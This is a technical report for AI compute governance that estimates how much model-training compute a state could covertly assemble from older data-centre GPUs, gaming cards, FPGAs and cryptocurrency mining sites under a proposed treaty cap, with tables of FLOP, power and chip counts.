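A state that gathered 100,000 V100s would have three and a half times as many as Summit. Their combined peak is 12,600 H100-equivalents, and at 40% utilisation they would perform

100,000 × (1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6 s) ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The table adds the A100 and a more cautious utilisation of 21%, the figure from the Apertus run on newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, because the other server parts, the network and the cooling also use power.

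| 100,000 chips | H100-equivalents | Chip power, MW | Site power, MW | 90 days at 21% | 90 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12,600 | 30 | 60 | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| A100 | 31,500 | 40 | 80 | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

For V100s the lower figure is more realistic. If the state trained the 300-billion-parameter model, each copy might take 256 32-gigabyte V100s, arranged in a pipeline of 32 stages with eight V100s each. The fleet would hold 390 copies. With 16 million tokens per batch, each copy would get only about 20 texts of 2,048 tokens, and the pipeline would be idle about 60% of the time. A batch four times as large would reduce that to 28%, but the model might learn less from each token. Other ways of splitting the model avoid the idle time but send more data over the network, which is often slow in servers of that age.

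The A100s are a much better prospect. At 40% utilisation they would need 93 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the upper bound for most of the 2026 Claude models. At 21% they would need about six months. They also have BF16 and enough memory for standard training methods. Electricity would cost more than with newer chips, but not prohibitively more. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives 1.37 kilowatts per H100, including its share of server and data-centre power, so H100s with the same peak performance as the 100,000 A100s would draw about 43 megawatts instead of 80. H100s matching the V100s would draw 17 megawatts instead of 60.

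A single country could plausibly assemble 100,000 A100s. China bought more than that many A800s in little over a year, and these match the A100 in arithmetic, though their chip-to-chip links are a third slower. Finding 100,000 V100s might be difficult. In the five-year case that is every V100 left in the world, while in the nine-year case it is about one in eight. (A state could also combine the two types in one run, with some further loss of speed.)

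### A small share of world compute, with poor records

Old accelerators provide a rapidly shrinking share of total AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, the A100's generation provided 87% of the computing power of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips at the end of 2022, and 21% two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by January 2026. Even in the nine-year case, the surviving V100s and A100s add up to about 4% of that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the share must be lower by now. This is a good reason not to worry about old chips if the concern is a state keeping up with open competitors.

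Under a treaty that stopped or capped training, a state's total FLOP would matter more than its share of the world's chips. At 40% utilisation, about 1,000 A100s or 2,600 V100s could reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Those 2,600 V100s are less than 1% of the number Nvidia sold. At 21% utilisation, about twice as many chips would be needed.

Records of the older chips are also poor. Epoch AI's sales database begins in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for AMD and Huawei, so it leaves out the P100, the V100 and the first year and a half of A100 sales. Nvidia and the server makers presumably have better records of their first buyers, but those records would not cover chips after resale. The three-year and nine-year cases differ by 550,000 H100-equivalents. A government that could not account for 50,000 old chips could say it had scrapped them. A register that started with newly made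 chips would miss all of this stock, and one that tried to include it would have a large margin of error.

The V100 problem would shrink over time, but the total stock of older accelerators is about to grow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company had sold 4 million H100s and related H200s by October 2025, not counting China. Those chips will be two generations behind too once frontier training moves to Rubin. Their combined peak performance is at least six times that of all the V100s and A100s that could still be working.

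## Gaming and other consumer GPUs

Consumer GPUs are graphics cards for games and home computers. The best ones have about a fifth of an H100's peak 16-bit performance and cost less than a tenth as much. However, they have no fast links to one another, which makes it hard to train one large model on many of them. About 2,500 top gaming cards in a small data centre could still reach the proposed treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. With ordinary training methods, much larger fleets would gain little. Other methods might help, but researchers have tested them with only a few dozen simultaneous copies of a model.

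### The cards compared

The table compares three generations of Nvidia's top gaming cards with the H100. The RTX 5090's specifications come from *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), and the H100's price comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The gaming cards' prices are Nvidia's list prices at launch, and shops have often charged more. The link column gives total bandwidth in both directions.

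| Card | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | 8-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Link to other cards, GB/s | Power, W | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 71 | – | 24 | 0.9 | 64 | 350 | $1,500 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 165 | 330 | 24 | 1.0 | 64 | 450 | $1,600 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 210 | 419 | 32 | 1.8 | 128 | 575 | $2,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 700 | $25,000 |

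These peaks assume that the card adds up its results in 32-bit precision, as training normally requires. Luo, Cui and colleagues point out that Nvidia artificially halves the RTX 5090's speed in this mode. Even so, the card offers about 2.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as an H100. Matching one H100 takes 4.7 RTX 5090s, which together draw 2.7 kilowatts, more than the H100 does.

Consumer GPUs trail the H100 by less in memory than in arithmetic. Five RTX 5090s have 160 gigabytes in total, twice as much as the one H100 they roughly replace. But that memory is divided among five cards, so the model has to be split into more pieces and more data has to move between cards.

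Gaming cards fall furthest behind H100s in communication. H100s in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated chip-to-chip connection, while gaming cards use PCIe, the ordinary expansion bus they plug into. *LLMQ* (2025) notes that recent consumer cards cannot send data directly to one another over this bus and have to route it through the host computer. When Luo, Cui and colleagues had eight RTX 5090s combine their results, the transfer rate was 14.75 gigabytes per second. A modified driver that allowed direct transfers raised this to 27. An H100's links can carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the gap is about thirtyfold with Nvidia's standard software and sixteenfold with the modified driver.

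### Splitting a 70-billion-parameter model

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.12 terabytes of memory for training. That would fill 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s, not counting intermediate results. A typical model of this size has 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers. The examples below use texts of 4,096 tokens and assume that each card sustains 40% of its peak computing speed while it is working.

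Tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix between cards, works poorly on gaming hardware because the cards must combine partial results four times per layer. An 80-layer model needs 320 of these exchanges per text, each covering 4,096 × 8,192 numbers, or 67 megabytes in 16-bit format. Eight RTX 5090s would take about 2.5 seconds for the exchanges at the standard speed and 2.6 seconds for the arithmetic, so they would be idle about half the time. Eight H100s would need less than 0.1 seconds for the exchanges and 0.5 seconds for the arithmetic.

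Alternatively, each card can process its own texts and store only a share of the parameters, collecting the rest from other cards as it reaches each layer. Each card then receives 140 gigabytes of parameters in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, and sends out 140 gigabytes of gradients. Luo, Cui and colleagues measured 8.9 gigabytes per second across three servers with standard drivers. At that speed the transfers would take 47 seconds, while the arithmetic for one text takes 20 seconds. If the cards did not compute during transfers, they would wait 70% of the time. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found the same share for a similar method on a consumer server. Processing several texts per transfer would reduce this share, but memory limits how many a card can process at once.

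Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication. Suppose 80 cards hold one layer each, which takes 14 gigabytes per card. For each text, a card passes 67 megabytes to the next card and later gets 67 megabytes of gradients back. Each transfer takes about 2 milliseconds over PCIe, compared with 260 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the bus is no longer a problem. But such a long pipeline has a lot of idle time. The idle share with 80 stages and m texts per copy is 79 ÷ (m + 79), by the formula in the previous section.

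The table applies this to updates of about 16 million tokens, or 4,096 texts. It assumes a network fast enough that averaging gradients takes little extra time.

| RTX 5090s | Copies of the model | Texts per copy | Idle share | Compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | 12 | 341 | 19% | 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 9,600 | 120 | 34 | 70% | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 96,000 | 1,200 | 3.4 | 96% | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

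The last tenfold increase in cards adds less than 40% to the compute. H100s with the same combined peak performance as the 96,000 cards would avoid most of this loss. Sixteen H100s can hold a copy of the model, in two pipeline stages of eight chips each. With three texts per copy, they would be idle about a quarter of the time.

Better software can shorten the pipeline. RoundPipe, a system by Luo, Gao and colleagues, keeps the model in the server's main memory and sends each layer to whichever card is free. With it, eight RTX 4090s fully trained models of up to 32 billion parameters. Throughput was at least 76% of what existing software achieved on eight A800s, the Chinese version of the A100. A server with about 1.4 terabytes of main memory might handle the 70-billion-parameter model this way, so that each copy would need 8 cards instead of 80. The 960 cards in the first row would then rarely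 be idle. At 9,600 cards, however, each server would get only three or four texts per update for its eight cards, and would also have to send 280 gigabytes to average its gradients with the others. The RoundPipe tests used a single server, so they did not measure the effect of this communication between servers.

### Local steps and compressed updates

In all these arrangements, every copy of the model has to be updated together. DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, lets the copies diverge temporarily. Each copy, or replica, starts a round with the same parameters and takes many ordinary training steps on its own data. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to get a pseudo-gradient. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients, apply the average to the shared starting parameters with some momentum from earlier rounds, and begin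 again. With 30 local steps per round, they communicate a thirtieth as often as they would if they synchronized after every step.

Each pseudo-gradient is still as large as the model. Uploading one for a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format would take five hours at 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives as typical for consumers. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes.

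In the version used for the largest run so far, SparseLoCo divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the 64 largest in each. It sends 2 bits for the value of each number and 12 bits for its position:

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The update is therefore 146 times smaller than in 32-bit format. The replica stores what it did not send in an error buffer, shrinks it by 5% and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. Small changes in a consistent direction accumulate until they are large enough to send. The buffer also serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum, which Sarfi and colleagues found works badly with this much compression. At 60 megabits per second, the upload for the 70-billion-parameter model would now take about four minutes.

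### Which runs used gaming cards

The largest run with this method, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), used data-centre chips rather than gaming cards. Each participant was expected to supply at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia chips newer than the H100. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Up to 20 replicas contributed to each round, averaging 16.9. They computed for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, then communicated for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

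Lidin and colleagues give each participant's download limit as 500 megabits per second. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 70 seconds, because each replica has to download a compressed update of about 2 gigabytes from each of the 19 others, which would take 10 minutes at that speed. The limit may have applied to each GPU instead. Downloads in this design also grow with the number of replicas, so a network of 1,000 would need a different way to combine updates.

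Every replica must hold the entire model, which fits on eight B200s but not on eight gaming cards, so runs on home computers must also split the model across the internet. In the pipeline above, sending 67 megabytes of intermediate results at 60 megabits per second takes 9 seconds, about 35 times as long as the card's arithmetic. These results are harder to compress than gradients because compression errors accumulate from layer to layer (*ResBM*, 2026). *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) restricts the values to a small set of directions that every card knows in advance, so the next card can rebuild them from up to 100 times less data.

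*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a public training run that used this compression on mostly consumer cards. Its 330 contributors joined and left freely over 40 days. The model was split into seven pipeline stages, and each worker held only one. Workers with the same stage averaged a small part of their parameters in the background, so no worker had to wait. The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. This is equivalent to 8.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or what 22 H100s sustain at 40% utilisation. The run was 63% as efficient as a centralised H100 run.

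Puro-2B, by contrast, was trained in one place. Luo, Cui and colleagues used 24 RTX 5090s, and later 96, in servers connected by a 400-gigabit network. The cards did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits. The model was small enough to need little splitting across cards, and utilisation reached 73%. Training speed per card fell by 19% when the team moved from 24 cards to 96. The team estimated that the final run cost $6,900.

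| Run | Hardware | Connection | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Data centre: up to 112 H100s | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Data centre: at least 8 B200s per replica | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | Mostly consumer cards | Internet | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
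| Puro-2B, 2026 | 24 to 96 RTX 5090s | One cluster | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP |

Both consumer runs exceeded the stricter proposed treaty limit of 10^22 FLOP, and Puro-2B did so with fewer than 100 cards in 18 days. Both used less than a thirtieth of the looser 10^24 FLOP limit.

Continuing to train an existing model is easier. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana et al., 2026) reports a speedup of more than fortyfold on connections of about 200 megabits per second, with results matching those of uncompressed training. A state could start from a published model and add the abilities it wanted.

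### Doubts about larger networks

Low-communication training gets worse as replicas are added. Sarfi and colleagues tested this on a model with 512 million parameters and 50 local steps per round. Ordinary training reached a loss (prediction error) of 2.69. With the best compression setting for each replica count, SparseLoCo reached 2.78 with 8 replicas, 2.80 with 16 and 2.88 with 32. DiLoCo did worse, at 2.81, 2.87 and 2.93.

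Epoch AI estimates that going from one DiLoCo replica to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 replicas would need six times as much compute as a central cluster, but nobody has tested this. Rahman's simulator predicts that networks of small sites could pass 10^25 FLOP, but it also relies on experiments with at most 16 replicas and models of up to 16 billion parameters. He extrapolates the number of replicas by a factor of up to 250, and his scenarios use data-centre chips. He acknowledges considerable uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP.

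Direct comparisons with ordinary training are scarce for large models. Sarfi and colleagues made them only up to 2 billion parameters, where SparseLoCo with 16 replicas reached a loss of 2.36, against 2.34 for ordinary training. They say an exact comparison for the 72-billion-parameter run was not practical. Lidin and colleagues instead compare Covenant-72B with Meta's Llama 2 70B, which it beats on some tests and trails on others despite being trained on about half as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training data have improved since, so similar scores could hide a real drop in performance caused by the training method. Pluralis-8B is better evidence, because Avraham and colleagues compared it with a centralised reference run and found only a small difference in loss.

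If Epoch AI's rule held, low-communication training would make part of the 96,000-card fleet's capacity useful. Each of the fleet's 1,200 model copies could take local steps with enough texts to keep its pipeline 81% busy. Together, the copies would perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training after a fourfold penalty. But the run would require 120 trillion tokens, and Rahman notes that even tens of trillions of distinct tokens are more than anyone has assembled from the open web. The state would do better to train a larger model, though each copy would then need more cards.

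### How many cards there are

Jon Peddie Research estimates that about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped worldwide in 2024. Five years at that rate would total 175 million cards. If the average card matched an RTX 4060, a common mid-range model with about 30 trillion FLOP/s, they would amount to roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, about a third of Epoch AI's total for AI chips at the end of 2025. But an RTX 4060 has only 8 gigabytes of memory, so most of this stock is of little use for large models.

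The top cards are much rarer. The RTX 4090 had a share of around 1% in the 2024 and 2025 hardware surveys of Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Steam reported 132 million monthly users in 2021, which suggests about 1.3 million of these cards. Nvidia's gaming revenue of about $11.4 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 gives a similar figure. If a tenth of that came from RTX 4090s at $1,200 each, Nvidia sold nearly a million that year. The survey mostly misses cards in servers, so one to two million seems a reasonable guess for the total. That would be 170,000 to 330,000 H100-equivalents, similar to the total for surviving A100s if chips last five years on average.

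### Homes, cafés and warehouses

Most gaming cards are in private homes, where they are nearly useless for a secret programme. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI. That is enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But the project had to ask the public for help, and a government that did the same for prohibited training would be putting its software on hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners could examine it and talk about it.

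Internet cafés have fewer owners and many cards in one room. Suppose a large café has 150 computers with RTX 4060s. Together they have 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory, which is barely enough for one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model. Their combined peak performance is about that of 4.5 H100s. A thousand such cafés would add up to 4,500 H100-equivalents, but they would have to close to their regular customers.

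The realistic concern is consumer GPUs installed in warehouses and small data centres. A state could buy new cards through shops and distributors or collect used ones, including former mining cards, though US export rules already restrict sales of the best models to China. Nvidia's licence terms discourage data-centre use, which is why Luo, Cui and colleagues found no widely available public rental market for the RTX 5090, but a government breaking a treaty would have little reason to follow them.

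The 2,500 RTX 5090s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would fit in a little over 300 servers. They would cost about $5 million at list price and draw 1.4 megawatts, or perhaps 3 megawatts including the rest of the site. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take over 150,000 cards at 40% utilisation, and no published method can train one model efficiently on anywhere near that many.

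## FPGAs and other reconfigurable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. Makers of telecoms equipment, radars and industrial machines use FPGAs to create a circuit for one job without paying a factory to produce a new chip. Even the strongest FPGAs have about a tenth of an H100's peak 16-bit performance, and there is no published case of training a large language model on them. Revenue figures suggest that a large state might have big FPGAs equivalent to up to 7,500 H100s on its territory, with many of the chips soldered into equipment used for other purposes.

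### How an FPGA works

Most of an FPGA is a grid of small logic blocks. A block typically contains a lookup table and a flip-flop, which holds one bit until the next clock cycle. A lookup table can reproduce any logical function of its inputs because it stores the output for every combination of them (*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025)). A table with six inputs stores 64 bits. Wires run in channels between the blocks, and transistors at the junctions act as switches that connect two wires or keep them apart (*Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018)). An engineer configures the chip by loading a file that fills in the tables and sets the switches.

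This flexibility takes up chip area. An ordinary chip needs a handful of transistors for a simple logic gate, while a six-input table needs several hundred, plus the switches around it. A signal also passes through several switches, each of which delays it, so the clock has to run more slowly. In 2007 Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose compared FPGAs with fixed chips made on the same process. FPGA circuits built only from logic blocks took about 35 times as much area and ran three to five times slower.

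FPGA makers therefore add blocks with fixed circuits. Digital signal processing (DSP) blocks multiply and add numbers, and block RAM stores data. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) notes that these blocks save programmable logic and allow higher clock rates. AMD, which bought the FPGA maker Xilinx in 2022, also equips some of its Versal chips with AI engines, which are arrays of small processors designed for neural network arithmetic.

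Nearly 90% of the 8-bit capacity of AMD Xilinx's VC2802 chip is in its AI engines, which are processors that engineers can program but not rewire. The *Versal® ACAP AI Core Series Product Selection Guide* (2022) lists 8-bit peaks of 202 trillion operations per second for the AI engines, 9 trillion for the DSP blocks and 17 trillion for all the programmable logic.

### The strongest chips

Altera, the other large FPGA maker, belonged to Intel until 2025. Its strongest chip with high-bandwidth memory is the Agilex 7 M-Series, which Altera's *Agilex® 7 M-Series* rates at 37 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. That peak assumes that each of its 12,300 DSP blocks does two multiply-adds per cycle at about 750 MHz:

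12,300 blocks × 4 FLOP × (7.5 × 10^8 cycles/s) ≈ 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The table compares it with AMD's chips and the H100. VentureBeat's *Intel claims new Agilex M series has unmatched memory bandwidth* (2022) gives the arithmetic rates for Versal HBM. The table uses that chip's 32-bit rate in place of its 16-bit rate. The 16-bit figure for the VC2802 is half its 8-bit rate, assuming the same ratio that AMD (2024) gives for the newer 2VE3858. AMD published the 2VE3858 figures as estimates before the first chips existed.

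| Chip | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | INT8 peak, trillion operations/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | H100-equivalents | Number equal to one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altera Agilex 7 M-Series | 37 | 89 | 0.82 | 0.037 | 27 |
| AMD Versal HBM | 17.5 | 75 | 0.82 | 0.018 | 57 |
| AMD VC1902 (AI engines) | 8, in FP32 | 133 | 0.14 | 0.008 | 124 |
| AMD VC2802 (AI engines) | about 101 | 202 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 |
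| AMD 2VE3858 (AI engines) | 92 | 184 | – | 0.09 | 11 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 |

The two kinds of FPGA have opposite weaknesses. The M-Series can do little arithmetic but has a lot of memory bandwidth, so it needs only about 45 operations per byte to run at full speed. The VC2802 can do nearly three times as much arithmetic but uses ordinary memory modules, so it would need almost 1,000 operations per byte, more than three times as many as an H100.

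FPGA makers rarely publish prices for their largest chips. AMD has listed the Alveo V80, a card with a Versal HBM chip, at about $9,500 and 190 watts. Matching one H100 would take 57 of these cards, costing about $540,000 and drawing nearly 11 kilowatts. AI engines use power more efficiently. AMD estimates that a VC1902 draws 87 watts while classifying images, but the estimate comes from a comparison meant to show the chip beating one from Altera.

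Altera's next generation won't change this much. The company claims 1.8 times the performance per watt, with samples due in the second half of 2027 (Furrier, 2026, *Altera unveils Agilex 2X, betting on AI developers to expand programmable computing*). At the same power, that gain would raise the M-Series figure to about 7% of an H100.

### Why engineers seldom train on FPGAs

FPGAs suit jobs that must process each piece of data quickly using a calculation that doesn't change. An engineer can lay out a neural network's layers in sequence on the chip, so that data passes through them without being held in external memory. According to Altera, data centres use its FPGAs for networking, preparing data and coordinating inference.

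FPGAs with HBM can also run language models for single users. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of this work, and the M-Series has a quarter of an H100's bandwidth. A customer quoted in Altera's 2025 production announcement claimed 3.5 times better performance per dollar than leading GPUs on this kind of work. Training depends much more on arithmetic, where the M-Series is 27 times slower than an H100.

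*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) gives three reasons why full training on FPGAs is less common: little on-chip memory, lower peak throughput than GPUs, and the difficulty of keeping up with changing training methods. An M-Series chip has 46 megabytes of on-chip memory, enough to train a model with about 3 million parameters at 16 bytes per parameter. Its 32 gigabytes of HBM are enough for 2 billion parameters, so low throughput is a bigger obstacle than memory capacity on the newest chips.

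Number formats widen the gap because FPGAs are fastest with the small integers that suit inference, while gradients need wider formats. The AI engines in the VC1902, for example, do 133 trillion operations per second in INT8 but only 8 trillion in FP32, and AMD's guide lists no 16-bit floating-point rate for them. AMD has since added 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point formats, so this matters less for its latest chips.

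Designing the circuit is also slow work. The software that turns a design into a configuration file must place every block and route every wire so that each signal arrives within one clock cycle. This takes hours for a large chip, while a programmer can change and restart a GPU program within minutes. A state planning a 90-day run could accept that delay for the final design, because it would load the same file onto every chip. The delay matters more during development, when engineers may revise the design hundreds of times. AI tools may reduce the labour. TECH+'s *FPGAのロジック容量を最大4倍に、Alteraが次世代「Agilex 2X」の技術詳細を説明* (2026) reports Altera's claim that its new assistant, QuartusIQ, cuts development time by up to half.

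A finished design may still run below the advertised clock rate. If a training circuit on the M-Series ran at 300 MHz, it could reach at most 40% of the chip's peak, even with every DSP block busy on every cycle.

### Training experiments

Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) made the most complete published attempt to train a transformer on an FPGA. In *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization*, they describe their design as the first FPGA accelerator for training transformers. They trained models of 37 to 94 megabytes (about 9 to 23 million parameters in 32-bit numbers) on a single Alveo U50, a small AMD data-centre card. The models learned to interpret flight-booking requests, one sentence of up to 32 tokens at a time.

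Even these models would not fit in the U50's 28 megabytes of on-chip memory, so the team never stored the full matrices. It replaced each one with a chain of small arrays that approximate the matrix when multiplied together, and trained only those arrays. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while the six arrays that replace it have 4,896 in total. The compressed models were 30 to 52 times smaller overall and about as accurate as the originals at understanding flight requests. That is a narrow task, and a general language model would probably lose much more accuracy from compression this strong.

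The comparison hardware was an RTX 3090 gaming card from 2020.

| Model and method | Time per pass through the data | Power | Energy per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters, ordinary training on RTX 3090 | 47 s | 150 W | 7.1 kJ |
| 9 million parameters, compressed training on RTX 3090 | 129 s | 138 W | 17.8 kJ |
| 9 million parameters, compressed training on FPGA | 191 s | 27 W | 5.1 kJ |
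| 23 million parameters, ordinary training on RTX 3090 | 108 s | 152 W | 16.4 kJ |
| 23 million parameters, compressed training on FPGA | 482 s | 27 W | 13.0 kJ |

In Tian and colleagues' comparison, the FPGA used only 20–30% less energy than ordinary training on the GPU and took four times as long. They emphasise a larger saving, with the FPGA using as little as a quarter of the GPU's energy, but that applies when the GPU runs a compressed training method to which it is poorly suited. The FPGA's time and power figures also come from the design software's reports.

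The GPU was almost idle in these tests because single short sentences gave it far too little work to do in parallel. The dataset has about 4,500 training sentences, so by the usual rule one pass with the smallest model takes about 8 × 10^12 FLOP. The GPU took 47 seconds per pass, which is roughly 0.5% of its peak 32-bit rate. All 40 passes of the training run take about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which would take the FPGA two hours and an H100 at 40% utilisation about a second.

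The team aimed to train small models on devices with little power and memory, so this result isn't a failure. The circuit ran at 100 MHz and used 40% of the chip's DSP blocks, so it could be improved, but it would have to improve many thousandfold to matter for a treaty.

Earlier experiments trained image-recognition networks. Tian and colleagues cite one in which an Intel Stratix 10 MX used 4.5 times less energy than a V100, though the network had only about 220,000 parameters. In 2018 Tong Geng and colleagues described FPDeep, which splits the training of larger image networks across a chain of FPGAs. They reported that speed grew in proportion to the number of chips, up to 83. Those networks had at most about 144 million parameters, but the result suggests that communication between FPGAs need not be the main problem. The M-Series has built-in 400-gigabit Ethernet, which is as fast as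 the link to an H100 in an AI data centre, even though the H100 is a much faster chip.

More recent work has not gone further. In *NeuronFabric*, Ukladchikov (2026) proposes running all of transformer training, including the optimiser, on an FPGA, but has so far built only a software prototype. Nobody has shown that FPGAs can train a language model with even a billion parameters, so any estimate of their utilisation at that scale is a guess.

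### How many there are

AMD and Altera do not publish sales by chip, so an estimate has to start from revenue. AMD reports 2025 revenue of $3.5 billion for its Embedded segment, which includes most of its FPGAs along with other products. 中财网's *AI机器人需求爆发 Altera年增长重回20%* (2026) gives Altera's revenue as $1.5 billion in 2024 and reports growth of more than 20% in 2025, which implies revenue of about $1.8 billion that year. It attributes Altera's earlier decline partly to customers buying GPUs for AI training instead.

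AMD's Embedded revenue reached $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). Schwiger's *Altera’s Growth Signals a Recovery in the FPGA Market* reports that Altera expects growth of about 25% for the year. A generous assumption of $7 billion a year on average for the two businesses combined gives $35 billion over five years.

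Most of this money probably bought small and medium-sized chips. If a fifth of it went on large ones at $9,500 each, the price of the V80 card, the two companies sold about 740,000 of them. At the M-Series rate, that is about 27,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. If all of them were as fast as the VC2802, it would be about 75,000. A state with a tenth of the world's stock would then have between 2,700 and 7,500 H100-equivalents. (Smaller makers, including several in China, would add a little, and so would older chips such as those on FPGA mining boards.)

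At 40% utilisation, 7,500 H100-equivalents would perform 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is best read as an upper bound. With 2,700 H100-equivalents and the 15% utilisation achieved on CPUs, the total would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, still three times the proposed treaty limit of 10^24. Both figures assume that the state could collect every large FPGA in the country. Many are on circuit boards designed for a single product, such as a mobile base station or a radar, without the memory or network connections that training needs.

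The largest known deployment belongs to Microsoft. In 2018 its engineers reported that the company had put FPGA network cards in all new servers for its Azure cloud since late 2015, in a fleet of more than a million servers. If a million of those chips each had the 1.4 trillion FLOP/s of an Arria 10, a mid-range Altera chip of that period, they would total only about 1,400 H100-equivalents. They also carry the servers' network traffic, so Microsoft could not use them for training without disrupting its cloud.

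Buying new FPGAs for secret training would make little sense. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would take about 8,700 M-Series chips at 40% utilisation, which would cost around $80 million at the V80's price. 2,500 gaming cards could do the same for about $5 million. A state would choose FPGAs only if it could not get anything better, or if inspectors watched everything else. FPGAs are hard to trace once sold. In 2022 a senior Ukrainian security official showed Reuters an Altera chip from the navigation system of a Russian guided rocket.

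### Coarse-grained reconfigurable chips

Some AI companies also describe their chips as reconfigurable, but these have much more in common with GPUs than with FPGAs. An engineer can connect individual bits in an FPGA, whereas these coarse-grained chips consist of complete arithmetic units and blocks of memory, and software controls only how data travels between them. Because each connection carries an entire number or group of numbers, the chip needs far fewer switches for each operation. The arithmetic units are fixed circuits, so they can be nearly as small and fast as those in a GPU.

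SambaNova, a Californian company, makes the best-known example. Its SN40L, from 2023, has a BF16 peak of 638 trillion FLOP/s, which is 0.64 H100-equivalents and equal to 17 M-Series FPGAs. It also has 64 gigabytes of HBM. Such chips can also handle large models. In 2023 SambaNova used an earlier generation to fine-tune BLOOMChat, a chat model with 176 billion parameters, although the underlying model had been trained on A100s.

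The SN40L belongs with AI accelerators in estimates of covert compute, whatever its maker calls it. AMD's chips with AI engines are harder to classify because they combine an FPGA with a small coarse-grained array. Their peak performance is far below the SN40L's, and their slow memory makes them a poor choice for training large models.

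## Cryptocurrency mining hardware and sites

Most cryptocurrency mining hardware cannot train AI models. The chips that mine Bitcoin are useless for training. The graphics cards that mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, can do some, but they are old and have little memory. The most useful part of a mine is its electricity supply, and several mining companies have turned their sites into AI data centres. A state that had about 73,000 H100s could power them at a 100-megawatt site.

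### Why Bitcoin chips cannot train a model

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle under a system called proof of work. A miner takes a short summary of recent transactions (the block header), inserts a trial number called a nonce, and runs the result through the hash function SHA-256 twice. The output looks like a random 256-bit number. If it falls below a target, the miner earns new bitcoin. Otherwise, the miner tries the next nonce.

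Miners use application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips whose circuits are fixed for one task. *AsicBoost* (2016) notes that Bitcoin ASICs run only the loop over nonces, while a separate computer prepares each header and sends it to the chip. *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019) describes an early ASIC, Goldstrike 1, which has a separate circuit for each of the 64 rounds in both SHA-256 passes, forming a pipeline of 128 stages. Each stage adds 32-bit whole numbers, shifts their bits and combines them with simple logic.

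Training needs multipliers and memory to hold the model, and this circuit has neither. Each stage holds twenty-four 32-bit numbers, so the whole pipeline holds about 12 kilobytes, all of it hashes in progress. The circuit has no instructions that could send the data anywhere else.

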